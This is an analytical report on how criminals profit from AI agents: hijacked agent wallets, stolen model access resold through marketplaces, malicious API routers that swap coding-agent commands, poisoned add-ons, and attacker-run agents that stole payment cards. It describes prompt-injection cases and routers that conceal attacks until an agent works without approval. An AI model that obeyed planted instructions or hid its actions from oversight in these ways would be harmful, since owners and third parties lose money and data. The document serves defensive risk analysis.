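In the profit formula, p was close to 1 once the attacker was inside, and nearly all the difficulty was in getting inside. Training AIXBT to ignore strangers would not have helped, because the orders came through the channel meant for its owners. The operators then moved to new servers and replaced their access keys. A spending limit could have reduced the loss if nobody could raise it from the same dashboard.

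### Larger losses blamed on agents

Belkin attributes a $40 million loss at Step Finance, a cryptocurrency company that then shut down, to an exploit of an AI agent. The article doesn't say which agent moved the money or who instructed it. It also treats losses of roughly $600 million at two other cryptocurrency projects, Drift and Kelp DAO, as related failures. But Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reports that Drift attributed its share of the loss to a takeover of its security council's administrative powers. Observers suspected that the attacker had deceived people. These cases aren't usable evidence about agents until someone shows what an agent did.

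The theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on October 29, 2026 is harder to classify because an AI tool played a part. According to the company's report, summarized in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers, in one case by sending an engineer a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, they used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a program that moved the money. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

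Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* notes that Binance has not explained how the attackers used the AI tool. The known facts suggest that the tool helped them get closer to the wallets but did not make the payments, so a spending limit on the tool would not have stopped the theft. The case better illustrates the danger of AI tools that can reach employees' computers than the danger of agents that can make payments.

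That leaves three losses in which an agent sent the money: Grok's wallet, AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde. They total about $530,000 on paper. If AIXBT's attacker kept everything, the recipients may have ended up with about $180,000, roughly what a ransomware gang collects from three typical payments. Including Binance would make the paper total about 12,000 times larger.

Three losses aren't enough to estimate how often such thefts happen, because nobody has counted how many agents with wallets were exposed to strangers' instructions. Three losses would be far more alarming among 1,000 such agents than among a million. Failed attempts are also missing from every case except Freysa. These cases became known partly because the agents were publicly known and anyone could inspect the transfers. If someone hijacks a private shopping agent, perhaps only its owner and a card company will see the evidence.

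Also in May, an attacker accessed 14 wallets at Bankr, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. The company promised to reimburse the owners. It was still investigating, so it is unclear whether the theft happened through its agent.

### How much time the owner has to object

CryptoSlate points out that no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency payment, so recovering it depends on counterparties, public pressure or law enforcement. Recovery is still possible, as the return of most of Grok's money shows. At Binance, about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the loss, had been frozen or intercepted by November 3. Onchain Diary says stablecoin issuers did most of this, with help from exchanges, and warns that frozen money has not yet been returned to anyone.

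Card payments and delayed bank transfers give the owner time to notice a theft and object. How much this helps depends on the size of the theft. Suppose an owner has a 30% chance each day of noticing a large theft but a 1% chance of noticing a small charge, and always gets the money back by objecting in time. If q is the daily chance of noticing and d is the number of days the owner has to object, the share of thefts the owner fails to reverse is (1 − q)^d. The probabilities and periods below are invented.

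| Payment | Days to object | Large thefts that survive | Small thefts that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Bank transfer with a two-day hold | 2 | 49% | 98% |
| Card payment open to dispute for 60 days | 60 | Almost none | 55% |

A two-day hold halves the return from large thefts but hardly affects small ones. Even a 60-day hold would let a thief keep more than half of the small charges. Irreversible payments therefore matter most to thieves who want to empty a wallet in one payment. Someone selling fake $3 licenses could do reasonably well even by taking cards, until the processor closed the account.

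### Limits and confirmation

A limit on each payment is much weaker than a limit on the daily total. If Bankrbot had limited each payment to $1,000, the thief would have needed 174 orders to take $174,000, but might have sent them all within an hour. With a limit of $1,000 a day, the same theft would have taken nearly six months.

CryptoSlate and Belkin both argue that software outside the language model should enforce such limits. Freysa's rule against paying was only an instruction to the model, so a player could get around it by changing the model's understanding of a payment. Ordinary code that blocked every outgoing transfer would have stopped the payment, however persuasive the message was.

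Payment services already offer some of these controls, but the rules in 2026 leave much up to the owner. Bankr's documentation describes a read-only mode and an option to limit payments to approved recipients. After the theft, Bankr also highlighted a setting that stops its agent from acting on replies on X. These settings are optional, so they do little to protect a wallet that nobody manages.

Not every service requires confirmation either. Belkin reports that three days after the theft, Amazon's cloud business launched AgentCore Payments with Coinbase and the payment company Stripe, and that agents using it don't have to wait for a person's approval. Five weeks later, the software company Consensys released an early version of MetaMask Agent Wallet, which lets agents make transactions on ten blockchain networks. Belkin complains that the industry has no shared standard for what counts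 as safe. A service that doesn't require approval can still limit spending, which may be the better control for small payments.

The average x402 payment is about 14 cents. If a person whose time is worth $20 an hour took five seconds to approve each one, the approval would cost nearly 3 cents, or about 20% of the payment. For a $5,000 transfer, even ten minutes of checking would cost less than 0.1%. An owner could reasonably let an agent make small payments without approval up to a daily limit, and require approval for larger payments and for any change to the limit.

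## Incidents involving stolen AI access, poisoned add-ons and criminal agents

Few thefts from agents' wallets are known, and the thieves kept little. Criminals have found steadier ways to exploit AI. Some steal access to AI models or hide malware in the add-ons that agents use, and a few now run agents that break into companies with little human supervision.

### How thieves find and sell AI access

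A company usually pays for AI through an API key, a password-like string that the provider uses to identify whom to bill. Anyone who copies the key can use the models at the company's expense. Other companies run a model on their own server, and some leave that server open to the internet. Security researchers call the theft of either kind of access LLMjacking.

Open servers are easy to find. F5's *AI capabilities are advancing faster than AI security* cites a January 2026 count by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys, which found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama in 130 countries. Ollama is a popular program for using AI models on one's own hardware. Search engines for internet-connected devices list such servers, so a thief may not need to scan for them.

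*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes how this access reaches buyers. Their employer, Pillar Security, set up decoy AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or about 972 a day. Bots first listed the open servers. Two to eight hours later, computers linked to a marketplace called silver.inc tested which models each server offered and how well they answered. The marketplace then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the official price, and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

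Cohen and Fogel call this the first publicly documented campaign of its kind, meaning one that combines systematic attacks on open AI servers with a complete resale business. Other sellers also trade in stolen or shared access. Sophos found one offering "brokered" keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and Rapid7 lists stolen AI accounts and hijacked keys among the goods commonly sold in the criminal AI market.

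At silver.inc's discounts, a thief collects $40 to $60 for every $100 of AI use, while the bank thieves described earlier kept about $20 of every $100 they took. Selling AI access is also simpler, because the customer gets a working product right away and nobody has to move money out of a victim's account.

Some resellers sell access to AI models for far less than the developers charge. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a study of 16 criminal forums by the security company Bitsight. One reseller, CloseRouter, offered the Chinese model GLM at 5.3 cents per million input tokens, compared with $1.12 from the developer. Pogorelec doesn't say that this access was stolen. Anyone can download GLM and run it on rented machines, so cheap hosting may explain part of the discount. If the access were stolen, a billion input tokens would bring the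 reseller $53 and could cost the victim $1,120.

### Stolen access that pays for attacks

A thief can also use stolen access rather than sell it. Bitsight found a seller advertising MONST3R-AI, an agent that looks for weaknesses in other people's systems. The buyer supplies stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, a list of targets and a spending cap, and the owners of the keys pay for the scans. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight could not verify this, and a scanner can produce many findings that are false or useless to a thief.

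*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes how Symantec caught an agent that looks for AI servers it can use. The operators found a Symantec decoy that looked like an open AI server and sent it their complete instructions. They told the model to find new targets, break in, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency, and they let it take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. The decoy carried out none of this, so the case shows what the operators wanted but not whether they ever succeeded or earned anything.

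Stolen AI access needs little or no cash-out because thieves can use it directly to commit crimes. In the profit formula, c is 1 for any access they use themselves, and v is what they would otherwise have paid for AI. But v is limited by how much AI a thief can use. For example, a thief who spends $500 a month on AI and steals access worth $10,000 a month saves only $500 by using it. To profit from the other $9,500, the thief has to sell it to customers, who would pay $3,800 to $5,700 at silver.inc's discounts.

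A thief can also use the surplus to mine cryptocurrency, which requires no customers. This works only if the thief controls the machine, because a stolen key gives access to a provider's model but not to the provider's processors.

Stolen access also protects attackers from being identified and banned. A provider that notices the abuse will ban the key's owner, while the attacker stays anonymous and moves on to another key. This protection may be worth more than the savings as AI gets cheaper. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* forecasts that LLMjacking will grow because many people expect AI computing costs to rise sharply. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a given level of ability has been falling about 13-fold a year, which should make each stolen key less valuable. The forecast and the estimate could both be right if attackers use many more tokens or insist on the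 newest models.

Using a stranger's server is also risky for a thief, because the server's owner can read everything the thief sends. Symantec learned about 74 tools in the agent's kit this way. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes decoys that caught other attackers running hacking agents on what they thought were hijacked models.

Customers of cheap AI take a similar risk, often without knowing it. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy server that somebody found and offered to others as part of a "free" AI service. A real coding agent connected to it and sent its session history, file contents and a list of its tools. The researcher who ran the decoy did nothing with them, but a criminal running such a server could have kept the files or sent the agent commands.

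### Routing services that tamper with agents

Many developers connect their agents to models through an API router, a service that passes requests to several AI companies and often charges less than they do. The router has access to every request and reply, including any passwords sent from the agent's files, and can change a reply before the agent acts on it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) notes that replies to a coding agent may contain file edits and commands, so a malicious router can change the software the agent is working on.

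Training the model to resist prompt injection doesn't help here. The model can behave perfectly, and the router can still replace its answer.

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and several partners measured how often this happens. Their paper, *Your Agent Is Mine*, is dated April 9, 2026, according to VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data*. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that the researchers bought access to 28 paid routers, mostly from online marketplaces, and collected 400 free ones. They ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment and planted credentials that the routers could steal.

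| What the router did | Routers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the agent's command or software package with a malicious one | 9 of 428 | 2.1% |
| Used a planted key to a cloud account | 17 of 400 free routers | 4.3% |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 1 of 428 | 0.2% |

Paying for a router gave no clear protection. One of the 28 paid routers replaced commands, as did eight of the 400 free ones, but one paid case is too few for a reliable comparison.

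Two of the nine hid what they were doing. One behaved honestly for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when an agent was working without asking for approval on certain kinds of programming projects, which is when an attack is most likely to work and least likely to be seen. Other routers may have waited longer than the test lasted, so the true shares could be higher. But the free routers came from public communities where anyone can post a link, so they are weak evidence about the services large companies use.

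OECD's *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* classifies the study as an incident with real financial harm, although the stolen money came from a wallet the researchers had left as bait. The theft is good evidence that a router operator will take money when it is available, but not that any customer has lost money.

The researchers also tested how far a leak can spread. They published an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in chat groups, and set up 20 poorly protected routers. Risky Bulletin's *Malicious LLM proxy routers found in the wild* reports that they later saw more than 400 sessions pass through these routers. An honest router may buy capacity from other routers, so one dishonest supplier can reach agents whose owners have never heard of it.

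### Malware disguised as add-ons

An agent's owner can give it new abilities by installing a tool or a "skill", a package of instructions and code for a particular kind of task. According to *MalTool* (2026), an attack through such an add-on works only if someone installs it, the agent chooses it for a task, and its code does something harmful. A language model can write the harmful code for about one to three cents, so most of the attacker's effort will go into getting the add-on installed and used.

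Public marketplaces help attackers reach victims, because anyone can publish an add-on and people looking for one have already decided to install something. Yomtov, of the security company Koi, counted 341 malicious skills written for OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers (cited in *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). According to the title of Koi's report, the bot they targeted also found them. The number of listings is a poor measure of harm, since a criminal can upload hundreds of skills that nobody installs.

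Other criminals have reused an old scheme with an AI theme. Pogorelec describes FakeGit, a campaign of about 7,600 fraudulent repositories on GitHub, where programmers share code. The repositories spread SmartLoader, a program that brings other malware onto the computer. More than 800 posed as agent skills or MCP servers, and one imitated a product from the software company Docker. The criminals wanted public directories of AI add-ons to list the fakes automatically.

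Roughly nine in ten FakeGit repositories were disguised as something other than AI add-ons, so the group already had a working way to infect computers and treated the add-ons as one more kind of bait. A new disguise, much like the second Internet Explorer exploit in the Symantec records, needs almost no development work. Infected computers have also long had buyers, so the group did not need a new way to make money. Computers that run AI agents should be worth more than most, because their owners may be programmers with keys to an employer's systems.

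Marketplaces would struggle to stop poisoned add-ons by removing them one at a time. A criminal who can write a replacement for a few cents loses very little, just as spammers lost little when they had to buy another web address. Checking publishers' identities might work better, because a convincing identity takes longer to replace than an add-on.

### Two card thefts run by agents

The best-documented criminal agents stole payment cards. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Gambit reconstructed from the thief's own server. The campaign began in July 2026 and targeted hundreds of online retailers. Between September 10 and 15, the operator started 105 attack projects and got into at least 27 companies, usually in less than a day.

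Three open-source agents did nearly all of the work. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, Strix looked for weaknesses, Cairn carried out attacks from start to finish, and Hermes ran the campaign and did some of the hacking. The operator typed 1,951 prompts, only a few per target. If writing each prompt and reading the results took two minutes, that would be about 65 hours of work.

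The security company SOCRadar reported a second case on November 30, again after finding the thief's server open on the internet. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) reports that the operator first examined 188 online merchants to learn which payment companies handled their cards. The operator then used Strix against 26 payment and marketing companies. A processor holds cards from many shops, so breaching one can yield as much as dozens of thefts from individual shops. SOCRadar has only medium confidence that Cairn's agents then copied the cards. The model costs for this case come from Faisal's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (2026).

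| | Retailers (Gambit) | Payment companies (SOCRadar) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks started | 105 in six days | 28 in nine days |
| Companies that lost stored cards | 2 | 3 |
| Cards stolen | More than 600,000, all unexpired | 737,793, of which 400,250 unexpired |
| Average model cost of a scan | $25.46 | $3.16 |
| Known model spending | $7,005.71 in four weeks | $75.77 for 24 of the 28 scans |

The $25 in the Gambit headline is the price of a scan, not of a break-in. If each of the 105 projects included one average scan, the scans cost about $2,700 in total, or $99 for each of the 27 companies. That $99 is still less than a quarter of the $439 criminals charge on average for access to a hacked system. SOCRadar's $3 figure leaves out whatever Cairn cost, as well as the cost of the thief's servers and more than 3,500 proxies that hid where the traffic came from.

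Most of the break-ins produced few known proceeds. All 600,000 cards in the Gambit case came from two companies. Similarly, two contracts accounted for nearly all the simulated proceeds in the smart-contract experiment. The Gambit operator also installed skimmers, which copy card details as customers type them. Sela counts skimmers at five companies, while Constantin reports 19 named victims and more than 100 other websites.

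Nobody has reported what either thief earned. Gambit estimates that its operator's whole campaign cost $12,000 to $18,000, so the operator would break even by clearing two or three cents per card. But a stolen card loses its value once the bank cancels it, and SOCRadar offered the card numbers to the banks that issued them. SOCRadar had not seen the cards on sale, although the thief had arranged them in a format that illegal card shops use. Only 184,965 came with the security code that many online shops ask for.

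Attempts that took little effort didn't always help the attackers. The operator in the SOCRadar case generated about 129.6 million combinations of usernames and passwords for payment and betting sites, but the surviving logs show no successful login. In the Gambit case, the agents' cleanup routine destroyed data at a bicycle retailer. The thief gained nothing from this, and losing data makes a shop much more likely to find the skimmer.

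Neither operator seems to have needed stolen AI access. Both used OpenRouter, a commercial router, and stolen access would have saved one of them about $7,000 in four weeks and the other less than $100. OpenRouter may not be a reliable choke point for crimes of this kind, because the operator in the SOCRadar case moved the last four scans to a different service, with a version of DeepSeek altered to refuse less often. Servers were just as easy to replace in the Gambit case. Gambit worked with Cloudflare and the nonprofit Shadowserver to block the thief's machines, but InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026) reports that new ones kept appearing.

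The choice of model mattered less to these thieves than one might expect. Gambit's operator used Claude Opus 4.6 to run the campaign and cheaper Chinese models for scanning and attacks. Cisco's Talos group studied logs that criminals had exposed by accident and found mostly closed models such as Claude and Gemini, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Bitsight saw skilled forum members move toward open models, though a criminal can use both kinds.

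These investigations all depended on a criminal's mistake. Thieves who protect their servers won't appear in them, and those thieves may be more skilled or earn more. Gambit also relies partly on the agents' own logs, which can record successes that never happened. The stolen cards and the skimmers on live websites are much firmer evidence.

### The break-ins that Sysdig recorded

On May 10, 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig recorded an attacker who entered through a known flaw in marimo, a tool for writing and running code in a web browser. According to Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, the attacker stole two cloud credentials, used them to get the key to another machine and copied an internal database. Clark says this took less than an hour, but the published timeline runs for nearly 69 minutes. Nothing visible happened for most of that time, and the last part, from the first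 use of the stolen credentials to the final copy, took just under six minutes.

Sysdig did not see the attacker's model or instructions, so it inferred the agent's involvement from the commands. They arrived from several internet addresses within seconds of each other and used passwords and names that earlier commands had just revealed. The attacker also guessed the contents of an unfamiliar database and left a note in Chinese that means "See what else we can do." Clark grants that a well-written script could produce some of these signs, but argues that neither a script nor a person explains all of them together. His argument is persuasive for the later steps, but the agent may have had no part in choosing the target or getting in.

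Clark calls the May case the first intrusion driven by an AI agent that Sysdig's team had captured. But in February, *Defending against autonomous, AI agent exploits* (Desai, 2026) described an "autonomous" attack from Sysdig's research, in which the attacker gained administrator privileges in under ten minutes. In August 2025, Anthropic had disclosed the extortion case involving Claude. Whether the May case came first depends on how much of the work an agent must do for an intrusion to count as agent-driven, and the answer makes little difference to defenders.

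In the attack Desai described, the attacker wanted access to the models on Bedrock, Amazon's AI service. An attacker who uses AI to steal access to models can then use those models in the next attack.

Clark believes that agents have changed the cost of such attacks more than what attackers can do. A person has to revise an attack script for each new company, while an agent can adapt as it goes. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes a later case that fits this account. On May 29, an agent got in through the same marimo flaw, then took a different route to the credentials that control a group of servers. Because both attacks began with that flaw, installing one available update would have stopped them.

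Neither attack is known to have made money. The May 10 attacker copied tables of passwords and keys, which have established buyers, but Clark doesn't identify a victim or say whether the machines were real or decoys.

### Unauthorized payments in India

In November 2026, CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, warned that attackers using AI had caused unauthorized payments at banks, financial companies and firms that handle payments for others (summarized in The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). The attackers falsified business records or changed approval rules so that the normal payment system would send the money and each payment would look legitimate.

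CERT-In did not name the attackers or say how much they took. India's cybercrime center describes attacks on financial companies that led to unauthorized transactions of several crore. One crore is 10 million rupees, or roughly $100,000, so the total was probably at least a few hundred thousand dollars. The thieves may have kept less, because they had to get the money out of the accounts that received it.

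It is unclear how much of this the agents did. In its November warning, CERT-In called the payment attacks "AI-assisted" and reported separately that agents were used to search for weaknesses and write exploits. It made a closer connection in an earlier advisory, which said that agents cut the time from the first break-in to the final damage from days to a few hours in a financially motivated campaign against Indian companies. CERT-In has also linked a group called Crafty Falcon to the use of several agent tools, including Cairn, in attacks on financial firms.

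Nothing in the warning suggests that the victims had AI agents of their own. Restricting what a company's agents may do would not have prevented these payments, but phoning the supplier to check a changed bank account might have. A weekly review of changes to company records could catch a ten-day attack in time, but not one that finished in an afternoon, unless the company also delayed payments to newly changed accounts.

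## Which agent capabilities attract attackers first

On present evidence, attackers are drawn first to AI access they can steal, then to the credentials that coding agents hold and their ability to run code. Irreversible payments rank below these, mainly because few agents can make them yet. Private mail and files rank lower still because a thief has to sort and sell each haul. Plenty of investment already goes into influencing product recommendations, but most of it comes from lawful marketers.

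### How far to trust each kind of evidence

| Evidence | What it shows best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Economic models | Which inputs matter | How large they are |
| Older cybercrime | Where criminals got stuck | Whether agents remove the obstacle |
| Priced experiments | What an attack costs | Whether anyone could sell the result |
| Criminal markets and bounties | What people offer and pay | Whether the goods work on strangers' agents |
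| Web scans | What people plant on public pages | What arrives by mail or behind a login |
| Incident reports | That an attack happened | How many others failed or stayed hidden |

Hughes and colleagues use a model by Anderson and colleagues in which a new crime goes through six stages: preconditions, barriers to entry, routes to scale, bottlenecks, weak defenders and saturation. Experiments that report costs mostly measure barriers to entry, while the studies of spam and money mules measure bottlenecks. Only incidents and sales can show that someone has found a route to scale.

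Hughes and colleagues consider laboratory demonstrations a poor guide to what criminals will adopt. They compare such demonstrations to Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by reading nearby parts of it very rapidly. Researchers can make Rowhammer work, but criminals hardly use it. The ranking below therefore gives most weight to incidents and sales, and relies on experiments where there is little other evidence.

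This weighting probably exaggerates the lead of stolen AI access because it relies on incident reports, and some thefts are easier to notice than others. A company whose AI access is stolen gets a bill for the attacker's usage, while the owner of a copied mailbox may never notice.

### The ranking

"High" always means more attractive to an attacker, so in the last column it means a low risk of getting caught. An asterisk marks a rating based only on theory or laboratory work.

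| Capability | Value within reach | Cash-out | Similar agents | Ease of reaching them | Safety for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Using paid model time | Medium: large bills, but resale at a steep discount | High: resellers take cryptocurrency | High: 175,000 open servers | High: search engines list them | Medium*: abuse points to the key's owner |
| 2. Holding credentials | High: stolen cloud keys led to a company database | Medium: buyers exist, but many logins expire | High: software and IT tools are 90% of downloads | Medium: owners must install a bad add-on or use a bad router | Medium*: a copied key leaves the original in place |
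| 3. Running code | Medium: access to a hacked system sells for $439 | Medium: brokers exist, but home computers fetch little | High: same download figures | Medium: contest teams broke into all three coding agents | Medium*: malware can stay hidden |
| 4. Paying, where final | Medium: $174,000 from one wallet, but 14 cents in a typical payment | High: no bank can reverse it | Low: $15 million in x402 payments in 11 months | Medium: a stranger's message emptied Grok's wallet, but most models refused a fake license | Medium: people identified Grok's thief |
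| 5. Reading private mail and files | High*: a model found over 600 passwords in old email | Low: most ransomware victims refuse to pay | Medium: 13 of 30 leading products automate office work | High*: some calendars add strangers' invitations | Medium*: extortion reveals the theft |
| 6. Dealing with customers | Low*: policy limits most refunds | High*: refunds go to the customer's own card | Medium*: many chatbots, but few that can pay | High*: anyone can start a chat | Low*: the company knows the customer |
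| 7. Trading | Low*: about $10 per deceived agent | Medium*: needs a brokerage account | Low: finance is part of a 5% share of downloads | High*: false news worked 62% of the time | Low*: brokers know their customers |
| Separate: recommending products, for a lawful marketer | Low*: a margin on each extra sale | High: ordinary card sales | High: marketers target all the major assistants | High: free software adds the button | High*: companies use their own names |

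One low rating can deter attackers from an otherwise attractive target, so the order depends first on how many low ratings a capability has, then on how much evidence from real crimes supports its other ratings. Ranking by cash-out alone would tie refunds with stolen AI access, even though the evidence on refunds comes from a test in which no money moved.

### Why AI access and coding agents lead

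Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes thefts of AI access that cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) summarizes Google's account of "LLM mixers", which pool stolen keys and resell access to models. One mixer charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. Google's researchers linked this mixer to someone who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

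The thief's income is probably far smaller than the victim's bill. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found nearly 900 active users at another cheap reseller, Poison Claude. If a mixer had that many customers paying $60 a month each, it would take in about $54,000 a month. Poison Claude ran on hoarded free credits from Amazon rather than stolen keys, so its popularity shows demand for cheap AI but doesn't show how much of the supply is stolen.

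Some of the demand for stolen AI access comes from other criminals. In ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, Clark says an attacker who runs a ransomware agent on stolen AI access pays "close to zero".

Stolen AI access would no longer rank first if most keys had a spending cap and worked only from the owner's network, two measures Kirk recommends. Cheaper AI could have the same effect. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, access worth $60 a month today will be worth less than $5 a month in a year to customers who don't need newer models.

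Credentials come second because criminals have already built large campaigns to steal them from people who use agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reports that the researcher Paul McCarty found 386 malicious OpenClaw skills disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools. The skills installed infostealers that took data including the keys to accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. Unit 42 cites an estimate by the security company Bitdefender that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analyzed in the platform's first weeks were malicious.

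McCarty's skills worked by persuading people, rather than their agents, to run harmful commands, so the campaign is better evidence of what thieves want than of how easily they can hijack an agent. It also shows why running code ranks just behind credentials, since the thieves used it mainly to get at the keys.

Stolen logins lose value quickly. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined data from infected computers, posted on August 2, 2026. Most login tokens of one common type expired within an hour of being created, but 1,843 tokens were still valid when the data was posted. The computers also held dozens of working API keys, which tend to last longer. If developers gave agents only short-lived keys for one task at a time, credentials could rank below payments as a target. Unit 42 says a malicious skill can use the agent's own logins. If platforms stopped add-ons from doing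 this, running code would rank lower too.

### Payments, private files and the laboratory cases

Agent payments still offer attackers little to steal, although in theory they should be near the top of the list of targets because an irreversible payment is almost cash already. x402 carried $15 million in its first 11 months, less than 2% of what ransomware gangs took in 2025. A thief who diverted 1% of that $15 million would have made $150,000, or about two and a half typical ransoms.

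Spending limits would not stop scams like the fake $3 license. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, that the low price may be deliberate. But such a scam needs many victims, and few agents can pay. If agents' final payments grew a hundredfold and owners didn't cap them, payments would probably overtake credentials as a target for attackers. If most services delayed or capped those payments, they could become a less attractive target than private files.

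The hijacking tools that Proofpoint found on criminal forums mostly look for files and passwords. This seems to contradict ranking private mail low, but a tool's seller gets paid whether or not the buyer can sell what it steals. Thieves may also hijack mail agents for passwords long before they do so for secrets, which were far more expensive to find in the Enron experiment. Private files would rank higher if marketplaces such as Leak Bazaar showed that they could sort stolen data cheaply and attract regular buyers.

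The rankings of customer service and trading are the least certain, because each rests largely on one experiment. Fraud against customer-service agents would become more attractive if companies let the agents send instant refunds to newly opened accounts. Trading would rank higher if many agents bought obscure cryptocurrency tokens. The same orders would move the price much further in such a small market, so an attacker who already held the token could make more than $10 per agent.

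### Why recommendations attract lawful money

Marketers seem to put more work into their planted text than thieves do. Google found that instructions to steal data were much less sophisticated than some that promoted businesses, including one apparently written by automated marketing software.

Investors also expect companies to pay for a place in AI answers. Fortune's *As AI threatens search, Profound raises $96 million* (2026) reports that the round valued Profound, which helps brands stay visible in AI answers, at $1 billion. Everything PR News' *Profound Valuation* (2026) reports that the company raised another $180 million in September at a valuation of $1.8 billion. These sums measure demand for influence over assistants in general, because helping a brand appear in answers is different from planting hidden instructions.

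If marketers could prove that planted recommendations lead to sales, criminals would probably start planting them too. They might also exploit the marketers' work. Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a company's website may also trust comments that strangers leave there. Legitimate businesses would invest less in hidden instructions if regulators treated the instructions as deceptive advertising, or if assistants stopped saving them to memory.

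### Why planted text is crude when hijacking is cheap

Hijacking a weak agent cost a few dollars or less in lab tests, but the instructions attackers planted on public web pages were mostly crude. Unit 42 found that 37.8% of the injections it detected were in text any visitor could read, and 85.2% used simple persuasion, such as a claim of special authority. There are three main explanations for why these attacks were so crude.

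| Explanation | What it predicts | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals earn enough from people | They ignore agents or add them to existing scams | The fake license page also sells to people | Thieves have already built a business around AI access |
| Cash-out is scarce | They invest where they can easily use or sell the proceeds | Stolen AI access has many sellers, while planted text aimed at data theft is crude | Few known thefts from agents' cryptocurrency wallets |
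| Scans look in the wrong places | Better attacks turn up in mail, calendars, social media and add-ons | Grok's thief used X, and criminals sell tools for email and calendars | Proofpoint has not seen such email attacks regularly or on a large scale |

Most criminals probably haven't changed methods because they already make money from people, especially through scams, as Proofpoint suspects and the work-averse model predicts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because criminals did start stealing AI access.

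The difficulty of cashing out better explains why attackers chose AI access and passwords, which they can readily use or sell. Hughes and colleagues also count cashing out among the dull tasks that criminals must automate before many kinds of cybercrime can grow. It doesn't explain why thefts from cryptocurrency wallets are still rare, since cryptocurrency is easy to cash out. Those thefts are probably rare because few agents are worth robbing.

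The scans miss a lot. Besides the gaps already described, criminals plan to put injections in advertisements that load only when someone opens the page. But Proofpoint sells email security, so it would be well placed to notice a large trade in hijacking by email. It didn't see one, which makes this explanation the weakest of the three, at least up to mid-2026. Add-ons are the main exception, because the web scans didn't cover the marketplaces where criminals were publishing hundreds of them.

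Injections in the laboratory and on the web may also differ less than they seem to. Nearly all the successful injections from one trained attacker claimed some authority, as many of the crude ones on the web do. Simple text can work against a weak enough agent, and criminals have no reason to pay for anything better until it stops working.

As more agents get wallets, it should become clearer why thieves leave them alone. If such agents become common and thieves still ignore them, the reason is probably that thieves earn enough from people. If thefts rise in step with the number of wallets, the lack of suitable victims mattered more.

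### Signs that an attack has become a business

A single case is weak evidence of where criminals are investing their money, because they can try almost anything once. Five signs suggest that they have moved from testing an attack to investing in it over time.

| Sign | Stolen AI access | Poisoned add-ons | Hijacking by planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat buyers | Likely: monthly plans | No clear sign | No clear sign |
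| Specialized sellers | Yes: sellers find, test and resell access | No clear sign | Some: tools from $150 a month |
| Falling prices | Possibly | No clear sign | No clear sign |
| Reused infrastructure | Yes: one marketplace sells many victims' access | Yes: 386 skills used one control server | Some: ten linked repositories |
| Upkeep after defenses change | Partial: checks that stolen access still works | No clear sign | No clear sign |

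Repeat purchases are good evidence that a product is useful, because someone who pays twice probably got something useful the first time. Praise on a forum is much weaker evidence. Sophos saw two new sellers of AI access quickly attract interest and endorsements, but a seller's friends can write endorsements.

The presence of specialized sellers suggests that a trade has enough customers to support a division of labor. For example, the marketplace silver.inc resells stolen AI access through Telegram and Discord, according to Sysdig. Some sellers of stolen logins also supply software that checks whether the logins still work.

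Falling prices are harder to interpret, since a seller may be responding to lower costs or to a lack of buyers. Silver.inc's discounts were 40–60% around January 2026, and Kirk reported some discounts of 70–90% in September. The services were different and some used free credits, so the figures don't establish a trend.

Reused infrastructure shows that someone expects to attack again, but it can make the number of attackers look larger than it is. For example, a single group may have published all 386 skills that shared a control server.

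Maintaining an attack is the most convincing sign, because an attacker who pays to repair a broken attack must expect it to earn more. Business Standard (2026) describes a thief who sent small test requests to check that stolen AI access still worked. The evidence would be stronger if the thief had restored access after the owner blocked it. For planted text, the equivalent would be a seller who updated the injections within days of each new model's release and kept the same customers.

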